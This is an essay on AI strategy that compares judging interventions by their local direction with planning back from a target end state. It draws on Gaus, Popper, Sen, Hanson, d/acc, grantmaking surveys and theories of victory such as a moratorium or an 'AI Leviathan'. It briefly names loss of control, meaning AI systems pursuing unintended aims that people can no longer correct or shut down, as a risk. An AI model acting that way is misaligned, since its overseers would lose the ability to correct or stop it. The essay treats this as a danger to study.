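# Judging AI strategy interventions by direction or by end state

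## Two ways to judge an intervention

AI strategy studies what governments, companies and other groups should do so that the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence goes well. An intervention is something one of them can do to change how AI development goes, such as funding a line of research, passing a law or pausing training (the long computing run that produces a new AI model). People who fund, propose or oppose interventions judge them in two ways, which often lead to different conclusions. Some ask whether an intervention pushes the world in the right direction from where it is now. Others ask whether it helps to reach a particular world worth reaching.

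In a hypothetical case, a country is considering a weak transparency law for AI. Every company that trains large models would have to publish a yearly description of the dangers it has tested for and the precautions it takes. No inspector would check the descriptions, and the fine for a false one would be small. A campaigner who compares the country with the law to the same country without it will probably favour the law. Outsiders learn something new, a few companies take more care because they have to write down what they do, and the cost is low.

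A colleague has a different outcome in mind, a binding international agreement under which states limit the most dangerous training and inspect one another's data centres. She asks how the law affects the chances of such an agreement. It might improve them, because a ministry that collects reports builds up staff who could later run inspections. But it could also hurt those chances: legislators who have just passed an AI law may think the matter closed, companies that have adapted to a lenient rule will resist a strict one, and foreign governments will not rely on reports that nobody checks. She can accept every fact the campaigner cites and still doubt that the law is worth the political effort.

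The campaigner is using directional reasoning, judging an intervention by whether it moves some feature of the world in the right direction from where things stand. The colleague is using end-state reasoning, judging it by whether it helps to reach a described target world. Both care about outcomes, so their disagreement differs from the philosophical one over whether to judge acts by results or by duties. It also has little to do with boldness, since a directional reasoner can back an enormous measure that looks like an improvement, and an end-state reasoner can back a tiny one as groundwork.

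The campaigner and the colleague need to know different things. The campaigner needs to know how the law affects the world as it is, and needs a view about which changes count as improvements. This approach can go wrong if the campaigner misjudges the local effects, or judges them correctly but overlooks where they lead. The colleague needs a target, some reason to think it is good, and a sequence of steps towards it that somebody could and would take. The colleague can go wrong by choosing a bad target, or a good one that no such steps would reach.

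### A landscape with several hills

Political philosophers explain the difference by comparing possible states of the world to points in a mountain landscape, where similar states lie close together and better states are higher. Directional reasoning means always stepping uphill. On a single smooth hill, this leads to the top. If there are several hills, it leads to the top of the nearest one, which may be low, and every further step from there goes down. End-state reasoning avoids this trap by heading straight for the highest hill, but the route may first descend into a valley, and without a map to the higher ground, the descent only leaves the walker worse off.

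The landscape has several peaks when the parts of a society affect one another. Gaus (2018), a political philosopher replying to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, borrowed a model of this from Stuart Kauffman's work on evolution. The model has N parts that can each be on or off, and each part's effect depends on K others. When K is zero, the parts contribute separately, so improving them one at a time leads to the best combination. When K is N − 1, each part's contribution depends on all the others, so a single change can greatly raise or lower the total. All but the smoothest landscapes have local peaks, which are combinations that any single change makes worse, although better combinations exist further away. Laws also interact in this way. A reporting rule is more useful where inspectors can check the reports, and inspectors achieve little where no court will act on what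 they find.

Gaus illustrated the problem with a numerical example. A society must decide whether to leave each of four matters (public goods, private goods, incomes and employment) to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy supplies public goods and markets handle the rest, and a market socialist scores this society at 50. In the socialist's ideal, which scores 100, voters decide everything except private goods. Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society's structure closer to the ideal, but while markets still set incomes, the wealthy might control the vote, and the score would fall to 40. Handing incomes to a bureaucracy would raise the score to 60, but it would put an expert elite in charge and so lead away from self-government. No single step both raises the score and brings the society closer to the ideal.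 Gaus called this dilemma "The Choice" and argued that it becomes almost certain to arise as the parts of a society and their interdependencies multiply.

In the example, the arrangement that scores 60 differs from the ideal in three of the four matters, just as the present one does. Gaus places it further away because he judges some kinds of rule to be more alike than others. "Towards" and "away" therefore depend on how the judge measures similarity, and an end-state reasoner has to choose a measure of similarity as well as a target.

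*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) uses a simulation to roughly estimate the trade-off between moving uphill and seeking the ideal. The simulation used a grid of 33 by 33 squares, each representing a possible society. A computer assigned the heights, with one to nineteen peaks and a single highest one. Both kinds of walker could see only the eight squares around them. Uphill walkers moved to the highest neighbouring square and stopped when none was higher than their own. Ideal-seekers knew where the best square was, and moved to the highest of the three neighbours closest to it. In a second experiment, the researchers removed between 3% and 39% of the squares to represent societies that nobody could bring about in practice, so an ideal-seeker's path could be blocked.

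| | Uphill, open ground | Ideal-seeking, open ground | Uphill, with gaps | Ideal-seeking, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the best square | 35% | 100% | 31% | 67% |
| Steps that went down | 0% | 17% | 0% | 19% |
| Share of the path below starting height | 0% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Average height of those who stopped short (best = 100) | about 58 | none did | 56 | 37 |
| Stopped lower than they started | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

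The 58 is calculated from two published figures. All the uphill walkers on open ground, including those who reached the top, stopped at an average height of 73. Since 35% reached the top, at a height of 100, the rest must have averaged about 58.

These percentages don't estimate the odds in any real choice, and Hankins and colleagues don't claim they do. They describe their first experiment as extremely generous to the ideal-seekers, who know where the ideal is and never see it move. It is also generous to the uphill walkers, who read the height of every neighbouring square without error, whereas people in AI strategy argue at length about whether a given step is an improvement at all.

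The pattern is more useful than the exact figures. Climbing limits losses but gives up some ambition. Aiming at the ideal requires sacrifices along the way, and where the way can be blocked, it also produces the worst failures. Its success depends heavily on how many routes are closed. With 6% of the squares missing, 98% of the ideal-seekers arrived, but with about a third missing, only 39% did. Even on ground with a single hill, only slightly more than half of the climbers reached the top, presumably because many began on flat land with no slope to follow. Directional reasoning gives no guidance where nobody can detect a local improvement.

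### The older argument about ideals

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) made the best-known case against letting a final goal govern political action. He described a "Utopian" engineer who first settles on a blueprint for an ideal state and then derives every practical step from it. Popper preferred the "piecemeal" engineer, who looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and fights those. This engineer may also have a blueprint, but he does not wait for one before acting.

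Popper's reasons are mostly about knowledge. People can agree that an evil exists, because those who suffer from it can say so, but few if any can judge a plan for a whole society. Such a plan will outlive the people who made it, and if their successors want something else, the steps already taken may lead away from the new aim. When the ideal is very distant, it is hard even to tell whether a step went towards it. A grand plan also needs strong central rule, and rulers who have learned to ignore complaints lose their way of finding out whether the plan is working. If a reform of one institution fails, the damage is limited, and the reformers can adjust it and try again.

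Popper did not object to every large aim. He wrote that a fairly concrete and achievable end may justify temporary measures that a more distant ideal never could, and he did not think that institutions for preventing armed aggression between states were a very difficult problem. By that standard, a binding agreement on AI is not utopian merely because it is ambitious. His distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering is also less sharp than the labels suggest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, when he wrote the book he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal planning.

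The political scientist Charles Lindblom came to a similar view by considering how administrators make policy. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would rank every relevant value, work out how much of one is worth how much of another, and compare all possible policies, including abolishing prices and markets. Lindblom called this the root method. Under the alternative, which he called the branch method, the administrator aims to keep prices level, considers a few other goals such as full employment, and disregards the rest. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* reproduces a contrast between the two methods, in which a user of the root method clarifies values before analysing policies, while a user of the branch method chooses goals in the course of analysing actions. Much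 AI policy is made by the branch method. For example, officials often discover how much secrecy they will tolerate only when they have to choose between two drafts of a disclosure rule.

In a 1979 sequel, Lindblom argued that a quick series of small changes can alter a situation sooner than infrequent large reforms can.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected the objection that "better" makes no sense without some idea of "best". In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) pointed out that knowing Everest is the tallest mountain does not help in comparing Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. His political example was the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance. One can judge that the country would be more just if they were insured, even though it would still not be perfectly just. An agreed ideal would not settle such comparisons either. If one society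 violates liberties and another distributes goods unfairly, we cannot work out which is further from the ideal from a description of the perfect society, because that description does not include a way to weigh the two faults.

Sen also conceded that a series of pairwise comparisons is sure to identify a best option only if the ranking is complete and consistent over a finite set of options, and he saw no reason to expect completeness. Someone who judges by direction can therefore rank many pairs correctly without learning which state is best.

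The philosopher A. John Simmons answered Sen with the mountain analogy. As Hankins and colleagues report his reply, we should aim for the highest peak in the territory, not just higher ground, and reaching that peak takes some knowledge of where it is. The danger is that a local improvement can block the way to the ideal.

This could happen with the transparency law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present world scores 50 and the weak law raises it to 55. An agreement with inspections would score 90, but the country must first build an inspectorate that replaces the existing rules. Until other states join, the inspectorate brings costs and few benefits, and the score is 45. The weak law therefore improves the present world, but it doubles the drop the country must accept on the way to the agreement, from 5 points to 10.

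Sen and Simmons disagree less than they appear to. Sen's mountain example shows how to compare two states of the world on their own merits. But part of an intervention's value depends on which later steps it makes easier or harder. Someone can agree with Sen that the world is better with the law than without it and still ask, as Simmons would, what the law will lead to.

Answering that requires some knowledge of the far side of the valley, and Gaus doubted that anyone knows enough. He asked how people can be sure about the more distant ideal if they can hardly predict how a society two changes away would work. He expected that a society approaching its ideal would drastically re-evaluate it, and might find that it had already passed that ideal. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes his 2016 book, which describes one side of the choice as "relatively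 certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice". These improvements are attractive mainly because they are relatively certain. When they are uncertain too, as they often are in AI policy, the case for taking them is weaker than the one Gaus made.

### The actors, the risks and the pace

Four sorts of actor matter most in AI strategy. Developers are the companies that train AI models, and a handful of them train the most capable ones. Governments pass laws, pay for research, buy AI for their armed forces and negotiate with one another. Funders, mainly foundations and wealthy donors, pay for research and advocacy. Campaigners press the other three to act. Each can make different interventions. A developer can stop its own training but cannot make a rival stop, and a government can bind the companies on its territory but needs other governments for a treaty. These actors do not fall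 into two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

Three dangers come up repeatedly. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. War could come from AI weapons, or from a state's fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Concentrated power means that a small group, in a company or a government, uses AI to do the work of the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A measure can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. Moving all advanced development into one guarded state project might make the systems easier to control, but it would also give them to whoever runs the state. Anyone who says that such a project moves the world in the right direction has already chosen which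 feature of the world to judge it by.

By late 2026, AI was changing from month to month, and developers were using it for a growing share of the research behind their next models. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, says in its essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain.

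This pace weakens one of Popper's premises, that the piecemeal engineer can tolerate mistakes because the damage is small and correction is easy. Correction takes time, since a law may need years to pass and more years to show results. If people lose control of an AI system for good, they cannot correct the mistake at all. The pace also hurts the planner, because a target and path set two years earlier may rest on facts that are no longer true.

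Forethought accepts Popper's objection to utopias, noting that past generations were confident about perfect societies that now look dystopian. But it finds his piecemeal method insufficient, because many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need some way to rank them. Its example is the choice between speeding AI up, for the sake of cures and abundance, and slowing it down to gain wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. A directional reasoner can partly answer this by estimating the size of each effect and prioritizing the largest. That works when the effects are of the same kind, but it gives little help in weighing earlier cures against a lower chance of war, which requires some view of what the gains are for.

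Someone who has to choose between interventions, or to check another person's choice, can use both kinds of reasoning, starting with the question that takes the least foresight:

1. Estimate which way the intervention pushes, and how hard.
2. Describe a target and plan back from it. A target together with a plausible strategy for reaching it is a theory of victory.
3. If no final state is clear enough to aim at, look for a waystation, an intermediate state from which people could still reach good final states, whichever of them proves best.
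4. Compare the intervention across the goals of people who disagree about the target.
5. Check for path dependence, the way early steps change which later steps are possible or cheap.
6. Ask how competitors will respond.
7. Check whether the effect reverses when the measure is larger or smaller, or comes earlier or later.
8. Decide, which may mean giving up a sure gain for an uncertain route or the reverse.

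## Estimating which way an intervention pushes

A directional estimate starts with a variable, meaning some feature of the world that the intervention would move. In AI strategy the usual candidates are:

- the speed of AI progress;
- one country's lead over its rivals;
- openness, or how much developers publish, including their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- state capacity, the staff, skills and legal powers with which a government can act on AI;
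- security against theft and sabotage.

"Safety" is too vague to use as a variable, because nobody could tell whether it had gone up.

The next step is to estimate the push, meaning how far the intervention would move the variable compared with what would have happened anyway. If a foundation pays for research that another foundation was about to fund, the only effect is to save the other foundation some money. Passing a law that the next parliament would have passed anyway makes a difference only for the years in between.

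Then comes the slope, which is the change in the chance of a good outcome when the variable moves by one unit. Slope times push gives the value of moving that variable. Most interventions move several, so the estimator adds up the products:

change in value ≈ (slope₁ × push₁) + (slope₂ × push₂) + …

Suppose a country is considering a law requiring security audits of AI developers. The numbers in this example are invented, and "points" are percentage points of the chance that the arrival of very powerful AI goes well.

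| Variable | Push | Slope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' security, on a five-step scale | up 1 step | +0.6 points per step | +0.6 |
| State capacity, in trained inspectors | up 20 | +0.01 points per inspector | +0.2 |
| The country's lead over its nearest rival | down 1 month | +0.3 points per month | −0.3 |
| All three | | | +0.5 |

The law would therefore add half a point. The third row assumes that the rival carries on as before, which it may not.

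Suppose that a campaign for the law would raise its chance of passing from 30% to 32%. The campaign is worth 2% of 0.5 points, or 0.01 points. Whether it is worth funding depends on its cost and what else the money could do. If the law passes, the campaigners may be tempted to claim the full 0.5 points, which is fifty times their expected contribution. But the chance that they made the difference is only one in sixteen, because the law would have passed without them in 30 of every 32 cases in which it passes with them.

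The formula holds only for small interventions, because it uses slopes measured at the world's current state. If 20 inspectors add 0.2 points, the formula implies that 1,000 would add 10, but a country with a dozen large data centres wouldn't have enough work for that many. For some interventions, such as slowing AI development, the effect may even reverse depending on size or timing.

Adding up the rows also assumes that each slope stays the same while the other variables move. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that protecting a model's weights from thieves is worth 1 point, and that publishing them so that outsiders can study the model is worth 0.6. Doing both is worth 0.6 points, not 1.6, because protection from theft adds nothing once anyone can download the weights. Gaus worried about this interdependence. Smaller pushes reduce the error it causes. Halving every push halves the predicted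 gain but cuts the error from changing slopes to roughly a quarter.

This problem doesn't affect one part of the campaign calculation, because two extra percentage points of probability are worth a fiftieth of the law's effect, however large the law is. But today's slopes may be a poor guide to the effect of a large law.

### Why start from where things stand

People can use this method even if they disagree about the end state. Someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI development and someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible may both want models to be harder to steal. They can support the same security grant without discussing their other goals.

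Judging by direction also suits actors with little power. A foundation that can shift a law's chances by two percentage points can ask what its own money would change, but it can't choose between future worlds, because governments, companies and events will determine nearly everything else.

Finally, a funder can see within a year or two whether the law passed and whether the ministry hired its inspectors. An end-state reasoner working towards an international agreement may wait a decade to learn whether the plan was any good.

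These advantages apply more to the push than to the slope. Early feedback shows that the inspectors exist and may show that they found some weak passwords, but it can't show that they made a catastrophe less likely. The slope has to include the effects of everything that happens later, including how the change affects other people's choices, so a directional reasoner who writes "+0.3 points per month of lead" is forecasting the distant future with one number. The two people who agreed about theft would probably disagree about that number, because one expects the leading country to use its lead for careful testing and the other expects it to build something dangerous sooner.

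### Pulling the rope sideways

In his 2007 post *Policy Tug-O-War*, the economist Robin Hanson advises people who want to improve policy but have little power. He describes policy as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. The status quo is a single point in that space, and insight consists of learning which directions from it lead to better policy. Political debate uses very few of these dimensions. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who could explain 85% of the variation in US Congressional votes with only one. He compares the debate to a tug-of-war between two teams, in which people pull largely to show which team they belong to.

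Hanson recommends "pulling the rope sideways", which means proposing policy changes on dimensions that the two sides aren't fighting over. He argues that few people will bother to resist such changes, and that because few have considered them, there is a better chance of finding a good one. On the main dimension, one more person has little influence and little reason to feel sure which direction is right. For taxes, he suggests holding constant the overall rate and the share that the rich pay, and asking how the mix of taxes could change, for example by making this year's tax depend on last year's income.

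The main tugs-of-war in AI policy are over how much to regulate and how fast AI should progress. A sideways pull might leave the amount of regulation unchanged but send developers' safety reports to a technical office that can test their claims, instead of a ministry that files them. In terms of the formula, the same effort produces a bigger push because nobody is pulling the other way.

Hanson admits that such proposals struggle to win support or attention. Audiences try to translate them into a position on the main rope, and if they can't, they suspect the speaker of disloyalty. Also, although a lack of opponents makes a push easier, it doesn't make the result more valuable. If the speed of AI progress matters far more than where reports are sent, the crowded rope may still be the one to pull. For example, a 1% chance of winning a measure worth 20 points has twice the expected value of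 a certain gain of 0.1 points.

### Speeding up protective technology

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the relative timing of inventions, delaying some that increase a risk and advancing others that reduce it, rather than speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, sorts the protective technologies by how they work. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon do. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does in place of coal.

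Sandberg's argument for trying to influence the order of inventions begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. The history of bans gives this some support. Sandberg reviews many, from margarine in Canada to blinding laser weapons, and finds none that was completely effective. Bans worked best where the technology needed large, visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where a single authority could decide and enforce. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, people can only choose what to have ready when it arrives. Cryptographers, for example, are developing encryption meant to withstand quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's codes.

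When many groups can each start a project alone, and each judges it with some error, one of them will probably start a harmful project by mistake. Having many groups also helps protective projects, because one willing funder is enough even if all the others misjudge the idea.

Sandbrink and colleagues point out that the approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Solar power suggests that timing can be changed. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so buying panels early made them cheap sooner.

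Foresight has a worse record. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military reason to stop him. American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is harder for general-purpose technologies and those with indirect effects.

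Because AI is so general-purpose, a funder can be more confident about a tool with one protective use, such as software that spots orders for dangerous DNA, than about research that makes AI models more reliable at everything. Reliability may prevent accidents, but it also makes the models more useful, which brings in customers and money for further development.

The best-known version of the idea is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in response to people who wanted to speed up technology in general. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with them that delay is very harmful, but wrote that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He wants more work on technologies that help people protect themselves, including vaccines,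 air filters, secure operating systems and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break.

Buterin argues that such technologies reduce the need for central control as well as preventing harm directly. For example, the faster people can make vaccines, the less reason governments have to pursue those who spread a disease. *My techno-optimism* also concedes that technologies can't be sorted perfectly into offensive and defensive, and that one technology may play different roles at different times.

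*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive acceleration where governments regulate AI only lightly. Preventing catastrophe this way would require defences to work in every relevant domain, since an attacker needs only one opening. In an invented example with five domains, where each defence has an independent 90% chance of holding, all five hold only 59% of the time.

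That is a serious objection to defensive acceleration as a complete strategy, but a much weaker one to funding a particular defence. Raising one of the five from 90% to 95% lifts the overall chance from 59% to 62%, which could be an excellent use of a grant, and the same paper acknowledges that the approach might avoid some risks. Buterin later proposed measures beyond defence. In January 2025, ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* reported his support for legal liability and for a global "soft pause" mechanism in industrial hardware, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%.

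### When nobody knows the sign

The sign of an intervention is whether its overall effect is good or bad, regardless of size. In AI strategy, people often don't know the sign. For the audit law, it depends on a single slope, the value of each month of lead. If a month is worth 1.3 points instead of 0.3, the third row becomes −1.3 and the law does more harm than good. Its total is then −0.5, instead of the +0.5 the law's supporters expected.

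Suppose there is a 35% chance of this. The law's expected effect is then 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.15 points, and the campaign's expected gain falls from 0.01 points to 0.003. At 50%, the expected gain would be zero. If the possible harm were twice as large as the possible benefit, a 35% chance of harm would make the campaign a bad idea, with an expected loss of 0.0005 points.

The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran into this problem when it began to fund AI governance. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led that work, used an example to show how "sign uncertainty" lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, creates 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm cuts the average to 20 units, at $50,000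 each. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it may no longer be better than the other things a foundation could fund. A funder who backs long shots can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

Muehlhauser wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals, if achieved, would clearly improve the odds. These goals are more specific than "reduce extreme AI risk" but broader than a single intervention. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might help, because economic growth makes politics less of a fight over fixed shares, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards.

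Even a formal model does not settle the sign of speed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out a simple one in which faster science makes people safer. Large organizations have the newest capabilities and use them for protection, while small ones, which may include attackers, lag T years behind. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is

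(s / o) × (1 + g)^T

where s and o are the shares of scientific capabilities that turn out to be protective and offensive. Faster growth raises the ratio even if science produces far more weapons than defences, because it widens the gap between the large organizations and the small. With a lag of ten years, raising growth from 2% to 4% multiplies the ratio by 1.21.

The model also allows for AI that gives small organizations immediate access to a fraction x of the capabilities they lack. If x is a half, the same increase in growth multiplies the ratio by only about 1.09, and if x is 1, growth makes no difference. The result also depends on where the danger comes from. A lag protects people against a small group that copies last decade's technology, but not against a leading developer that loses control of its newest system. In that case, faster progress mainly leaves less time for testing.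 Someone who worries about terrorists and someone who worries about loss of control can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about whether faster progress helps or harms.

In 2021 Muehlhauser was even more pessimistic. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he reported very little consensus on which intermediate goals were net positive. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of existential catastrophe, and he thought there might be less consensus than a few years before. He still considered a few goals clearly worth pursuing, such as particular lines of research on making AI systems do what their designers want, and wider awareness of how hard it is to be highly confident that an advanced system is safe.

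Rethink Priorities, a think tank, then put the question to more people in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In October and November 2022, its researchers wrote to 229 people they had reason to think knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, one that gives great weight to the far future. They received 107 replies. The survey asked how respondents would feel about funding each of 53 intermediate goals, what other goals they would suggest, and what overall plan they would propose for a good long-term outcome. It also asked how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and when they expected AI to transform the world. The public announcement describes only the survey's design, and Rethink Priorities asks readers to follow its policy on sharing the results.

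More recent surveys have asked other questions:

- GovAI's *New Survey* (2023) found broad expert agreement on what AI companies should do. For instance, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, ranks dangers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030.
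- Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports on how people in that profession weigh AI's risks against the strategic need to use it.
- Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), describe what foreign policy specialists expect by 2035.

These help with parts of the estimate, but none of them replaces a survey on the sign of intermediate goals. People can agree that a company should test its models and disagree about whether a government should slow the company down. A high probability of catastrophe is a reason to pay attention to a danger, but it doesn't show whether a given law would raise or lower that probability. The survey that Brandt and Segal describe comes closest to explaining why signs are so hard to settle. In it, 46% of respondents expected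 the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. A law that depends on supervising a handful of companies could work well in the first case, but in the second it could merely handicap the companies that obey it.

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue that people choose policy objectives based on their larger views of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. If they are right, more data about a law's immediate effects often won't narrow disagreement about that law.

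Research into an intervention's sign can still be worth more than the intervention itself. If the campaigners could learn in advance whether the audit law would help or harm, they would campaign only in the 65% of cases where it helps. Their expected gain would be 0.0065 points, more than twice the 0.003 they expect if they act without knowing. Perfect knowledge is unattainable, but the calculation helps to explain why Open Philanthropy funded research on which goals to pursue and training for people who could act once the answers were clearer.

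### Symptoms of a bad estimate

The most common mistake is to count activity as effect. If an organization gave legislators forty briefings and published a report that ten thousand people read, its effect is whatever legislators did differently as a result, which may be nothing. A related mistake is to estimate the effect by comparing the world before and after the intervention. If companies were already tightening security because of a run of thefts, a grant that coincided with the improvement may have contributed very little.

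An estimate that covers only one variable is also suspect. Without its third row, the audit law is worth 0.8 points and looks like an easy choice. A checker should ask what else the measure would affect, and should be just as wary of a long list of only favourable effects. Few measures change anything important without worsening some other variable, so such a list usually means its author stopped looking for unfavourable effects.

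People also readily assume that "safety" research or "defensive" technology has a positive slope because of its name, but the name only reflects what somebody hoped it would do. The range of an estimate reveals this assumption. If specialists disagree about whether a measure helps, an estimate of "between 0.1 and 0.9 points" covers only uncertainty about the size of the benefit and leaves out the possibility of harm.

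A precise estimate can still be unreliable. The campaign's estimated gain of 0.003 points assumes a 35% chance of harm, and hardly anyone could justify choosing 35% over 45%. At 45%, the gain shrinks by two-thirds. A useful estimate includes an explanation of which input matters most and where that input came from.

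## Describing a final state and planning back from it

Every directional estimate includes a guess about where a change eventually leads. End-state reasoning makes that guess explicit. In backward planning, the planner describes a target world, asks what must come just before it, then what must come before that, and continues back to something a person could do this year.

The term "theory of victory" comes from warfare and means a target together with a strategy. In 2024 Katzke and Bullock, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, set out what it should mean for AI. They argued that AI governance should aim at existential security, a state in which the risk of a permanent catastrophe from AI is negligible, either for good or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

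### What a theory of victory has to contain

Katzke and Bullock judge the target by two standards. It must stay secure for a very long time, with an expected time to failure of roughly several hundred or several thousand years. It must also keep options open, so that people who later learn more about what they want aren't stuck with a mediocre world just because it was safe. A permanent global police state might be secure, but it would fail the second standard. The target doesn't have to be a flourishing society, but people must still be able to build one from it.

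The strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do. Persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once gives people a clear task but isn't plausible. Hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI progress doesn't tell anyone what to do.

The target and strategy must also work across different scenarios, since nobody yet knows how soon very powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or how hard it will be to control. Because one plan is unlikely to suit every scenario, Katzke and Bullock expect a good theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans, such as one target and strategy if AI arrives quickly and another if it arrives slowly.

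The demand for negligible risk may look excessive, because people live with small constant risks all the time. But if the chance of catastrophe is p each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% a year, this comes to 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years.

By the same arithmetic, the lower end of Katzke and Bullock's own requirement is lenient. If the risk is constant, an expected 300 years to failure means a risk of a third of a percent a year, or 28% over a century, which few people would call negligible. If the annual risk instead starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 18%. Someone checking a target should therefore ask both how low the risk would be at the start and what would make it keep falling.

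### Three candidates

Katzke and Bullock examine three theories of victory without choosing between them.

The simplest final state is a moratorium, an international agreement that indefinitely stops AI development beyond some threshold. While it lasts, nobody builds the dangerous systems, people can still use weaker ones, and governments can lift it once they have good safeguards. It would be hard to reach and maintain, because every state would be giving up large benefits and would fear that a rival was secretly continuing. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which Katzke and Bullock quote, the limit on computing power would fall over the years, because better methods achieve the same result with less. Governments would not be exempt, and they would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

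*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) works out the strategy in more detail, with the full text of an example treaty and a commentary. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

The next candidate is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that could stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Either the first developer or a group of states could set it up. It would make enforcement much easier, but any mistake in its design might be permanent. Katzke and Bullock also find the idea badly underspecified, because it leaves open who would build the system and whose interests it would serve.

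They suggest that a Leviathan isn't worth building if the first such system is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. But this compares a chance of failure with a chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first system has a 30% chance of pursuing harmful goals and a moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding. By their test, the Leviathan isn't worth building, although it would work 70% of the time. They should compare 70% with 20% and adjust for how bad each failure would be. People could perhaps try something else after a failed moratorium, which might never be possible after a failed Leviathan.

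The last candidate is defensive acceleration, treated here as a final state rather than a direction. In that state, protective uses of AI permanently stay ahead of harmful ones. This keeps options open because no technology would be off-limits forever. But private companies have no particular incentive to develop the protective uses first, and slowing the harmful ones might require the same international agreement as a moratorium. Katzke and Bullock think defensive acceleration may work better as a complement to another plan than alone.

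### The nuclear proposals of the 1940s

The moratorium and the Leviathan both have precedents in proposals for ending the danger of nuclear war. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before an arms race began. President Roosevelt was interested at first but deferred to Winston Churchill, whose meeting with Bohr went badly.

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had the bomb. Soon after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority that would control all uranium, have its own armed forces, and be the only body able to make nuclear weapons. To get there, the United States would use its temporary superiority to disarm every country outside a close alliance, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary.

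Albert Einstein also wanted a world government but rejected going to war for it. Defeating the Soviet Union would have taken a ground invasion and left Western Europe in ruins. He preferred to found a federation and keep inviting the Soviet bloc to join. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, held a similar view for a time. Agreement on a final state can leave most practical questions open. Russell and Einstein had nearly the same goal, but Russell was prepared to start a war that Einstein wanted to prevent.

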